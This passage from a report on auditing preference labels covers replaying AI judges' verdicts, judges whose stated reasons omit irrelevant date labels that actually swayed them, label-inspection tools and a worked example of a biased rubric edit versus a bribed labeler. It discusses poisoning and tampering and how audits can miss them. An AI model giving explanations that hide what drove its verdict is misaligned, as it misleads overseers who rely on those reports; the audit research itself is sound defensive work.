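A verdict that changes on replay is therefore weak evidence of tampering. The auditor should first replay labels that nobody suspects. If 2 percent of those change but 30 percent of the labels in a suspicious batch do, rounding is unlikely to explain the difference. Storing the judge's probabilities also helps, since rounding could move the probability for answer A from 50.1 to 49.9 percent but not from 95 to 5.

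Replay is good at detecting labels that were altered after the judge produced them, including by compromised software that carries the verdicts back to the developer. It can't detect a backdoor in the judge's weights or a bad rule in its rubric, because the judge will give the same bad verdict again. It also depends on an accurate log. Someone who can edit both the labels and the log can make them match, so the developer should keep a copy of the log that the people who manage the labels can't change.

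### Whether a judge's reasons explain its verdict

Many AI judges write a reason for each verdict, but the reason may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' explanations of themselves trade some faithfulness for plausibility, and that readers rely too much on wrong explanations.

Marioriyad and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant notes to pairs of answers. One note might say that an answer was from 1950 and the other that it was from 2025. The researchers then swapped the notes and asked the judges again. They tested six judges, all now out of date, on 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative writing, and checked whether each judge's reasons mentioned the notes.

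Claude 3 Haiku chose the first piece of creative writing 71 percentage points more often when that piece was labeled 2025, but never mentioned the date as a reason. For GPT-4o, the effect was 30 points on factual answers and 16 points on creative writing, and GPT-4o never mentioned the date either. A 30-point effect means the date decided at least 30 percent of the verdicts, so a judge that reported its reasons accurately would have mentioned the date about that often.

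On factual answers, two judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, mentioned the date in 46 and 57 percent of their reasons. On creative writing, these figures fell to 0 and 5 percent, although the date still shifted their choices by about 30 points. An auditor who found a judge's reasons reliable on one task could therefore be wrong to trust them on another. *The Silent Judge* (2025), which used the same two measures, found that no judge ever mentioned the labels.

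There is some disagreement about what this omission means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint it received. A judge that calls the answer dated 2025 "more accurate" might omit the date and still describe a real step in its reasoning. Either way, an auditor can't tell from the stated reason that an irrelevant label changed the verdict.

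The explanation can also change when the verdict doesn't. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had judges compare summaries with no labels, with true or false labels about whether a language model wrote them, and with impressive but meaningless badges. Both verdicts and explanations moved substantially toward the labels. In their remedy, the judge writes notes on each summary, with quoted evidence, before it states a preference. It can't edit these notes and must base its scores on them alone. This made judges much less sensitive to the labels and gives an auditor quotations to check, but a judge could still be biased in what it chooses to quote.

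A better way to find out what drives a verdict is to change one thing in the input and run the judge again. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) did this with recent judges that checked whether documents were up to date. When the judges also received an incomplete record about the documents, they missed problems they had caught from the texts alone. After a warning that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of those problems, but false alarms also returned to about their earlier level. The judges had apparently switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two together.

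An auditor can't run this kind of test as cleanly on a person, because the person will remember the first version. The auditor could show each version to a different group, but that would show only what influences people on average, not why one labeler made a particular choice.

### Tools that work on the labels themselves

Some tools need only the answers and the labels, so they work whether the labels came from people or from an AI judge. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) reverses the method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. It has a language model suggest written principles, such as a preference for more detailed answers, that would explain a set of preference labels. An AI judge then applies the principles to test how well they reproduce the original labels. People can also check the principles for biases.

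In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues use a program that breaks the differences between answers down into a limited number of features, which people can then describe in words, and measures which of them predict the labels. Nobody has to guess in advance that length or flattery might matter. Among other things, they found that voters on Chatbot Arena tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic answers. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has the related aim of expressing what a preference model has inferred in ordinary language and letting people edit it.

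These tools can uncover a broad bias but can't show where it came from. A file full of votes against refusals might reflect users' honest annoyance or an attack like Rando and Tramèr's. The tools are also likely to miss a narrow bias. In the earlier example, a principle that accounted for all 25 false labels about the drug would raise the share of correctly reproduced labels by at most half a percentage point, so a tool that selects the most useful principles would probably drop it. An auditor would be more likely to find such a bias by running the tool separately on each topic, worker or version of a rubric.

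Consistency checks can prove that something is wrong even when nobody knows the correct answers. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed on 27.4 percent of comparisons. If every comparison has one correct answer, at least one of two such labelers is wrong each time they disagree, so their accuracies can't both exceed 86.3 percent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this to tests with more than two possible answers. Its method tries every possible count of comparisons whose correct answer is A, B or a tie, and raises an alarm if no combination of counts would let all the judges meet a chosen standard.

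Corrada-Emmanuel's example has 25 comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4 chose A 5 times and B 10 times, and called 10 ties. A group of researchers chose A 4 times and B 18 times, and called 3 ties. If both were right at least 70 percent of the time on each type of comparison, B could be the correct answer at most 14 times, because GPT-4 chose it only 10 times. By the same reasoning, the researchers' choices mean A could be correct at most 5 times and a tie at most 4 times. Those limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons, so GPT-4 or the researchers must have been right less than 70 percent of the time on at least one type.

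The published counts contradict Corrada-Emmanuel's claim that the alarm goes off even at a standard of 50 percent. If the correct answers were 3 As, 18 Bs and 4 ties, GPT-4 and the researchers could both have been right more than half the time on every type of answer. The alarm is right at a standard of 70 percent, however. Judged by the majority of human experts, GPT-4 recognized only 25 percent of the As, and the researchers only 14 percent of the ties.

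This kind of alarm can't identify which judge is at fault. It also misses cases where judges agree on a wrong answer, for example because they share an edited rubric.

### The same batch with two different causes

Suppose a developer notices that its new model dismisses complaints about a certain airline. The training data contains 1,000 comparisons about such complaints, each with one answer that sides with the airline. The answer siding with the airline won in 650 of them, while trusted reviewers would choose it in about 500.

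If people made the labels, the auditor can sort them by account. Suppose 39 accounts produced 700 labels, 350 of which favor the airline, and one other account produced 300 labels, all of which favor the airline. All 40 workers had the same manual, so the manual probably didn't cause the difference, but someone might have sent this one worker a private message.

The auditor can then have other people repeat the 300 comparisons. At three minutes each, this takes 15 hours per person, and they would probably side with the airline about 150 times. That would confirm that the labels are unusual but wouldn't explain why. A bribe, a misread rule or a chatbot with an odd prompt could all produce the same 300 labels. To tell these causes apart, the auditor would have to find out who was using the account and then obtain messages, payment records or a confession.

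Suppose an AI judge made the same labels. The auditor sorts them by rubric version and finds that 350 of the 700 verdicts under the old rubric were for the airline, as were all 300 under the new one. The auditor then compares the two rubrics and finds that the new one adds an instruction to prefer answers that don't repeat unproven accusations.

The auditor can have the judge label all 1,000 comparisons under each rubric, perhaps in a few minutes. If the airline wins about 500 times under the old rubric and nearly 1,000 times under the new one, the edit caused the bias. The auditor can then delete only the new sentence and run the judge again to see whether that sentence was responsible. The auditor should also try the new rubric on complaints about banks, landlords and hospitals, because the edit may have changed many labels outside this batch.

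The cause of the verdicts is much clearer than in the worker's case, but the editor's motive isn't. An honest editor could have written the new sentence, which sounds reasonable and might well have passed validation on a benchmark. Ding and colleagues had a language model revise the rubrics and presented some of the judge's correct verdicts to it as errors. With no sign that someone had reversed the labels, the model tried to fix these supposed errors and made the rubric worse. An auditor therefore needs the examples that prompted an edit as well as the edit.

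### What outsiders can see

People outside the developer can check very little of this. They can sometimes learn which labeling companies a developer uses, often from investigators. According to Tech Policy Press, the Dutch research group SOMO found that Amazon had 18 suppliers of data work, including Scale AI and Appen. Appen worked for every Big Tech company in the study except Google, which had ended its contract after American workers asked for a raise from $10 to $14 an hour.

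Even these connections can be uncertain. noyb's announcement lists Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic as Scale AI customers, but Rijo notes that the complaints name only Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A list of suppliers also doesn't show which ones provided preference labels for a particular model.

An outsider can't rerun a judge's verdict because Anthropic's public documents on Claude Opus 5 leave out the rubrics and the names of the judge models. Researchers can run tools such as *Inverse Constitutional AI* on the preference data that Anthropic released years ago, but the results may have little to do with its current models. They can also test the finished model, for instance by measuring how often it sides with the airline in the airline example, but they couldn't tell whether a worker, a rubric or something in pretraining was the cause.

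European workers can also legally ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. The answers might at least show what records exist for a later audit. According to Popular AI, noyb says that four Outlier workers made such requests and that Scale AI never answered them.
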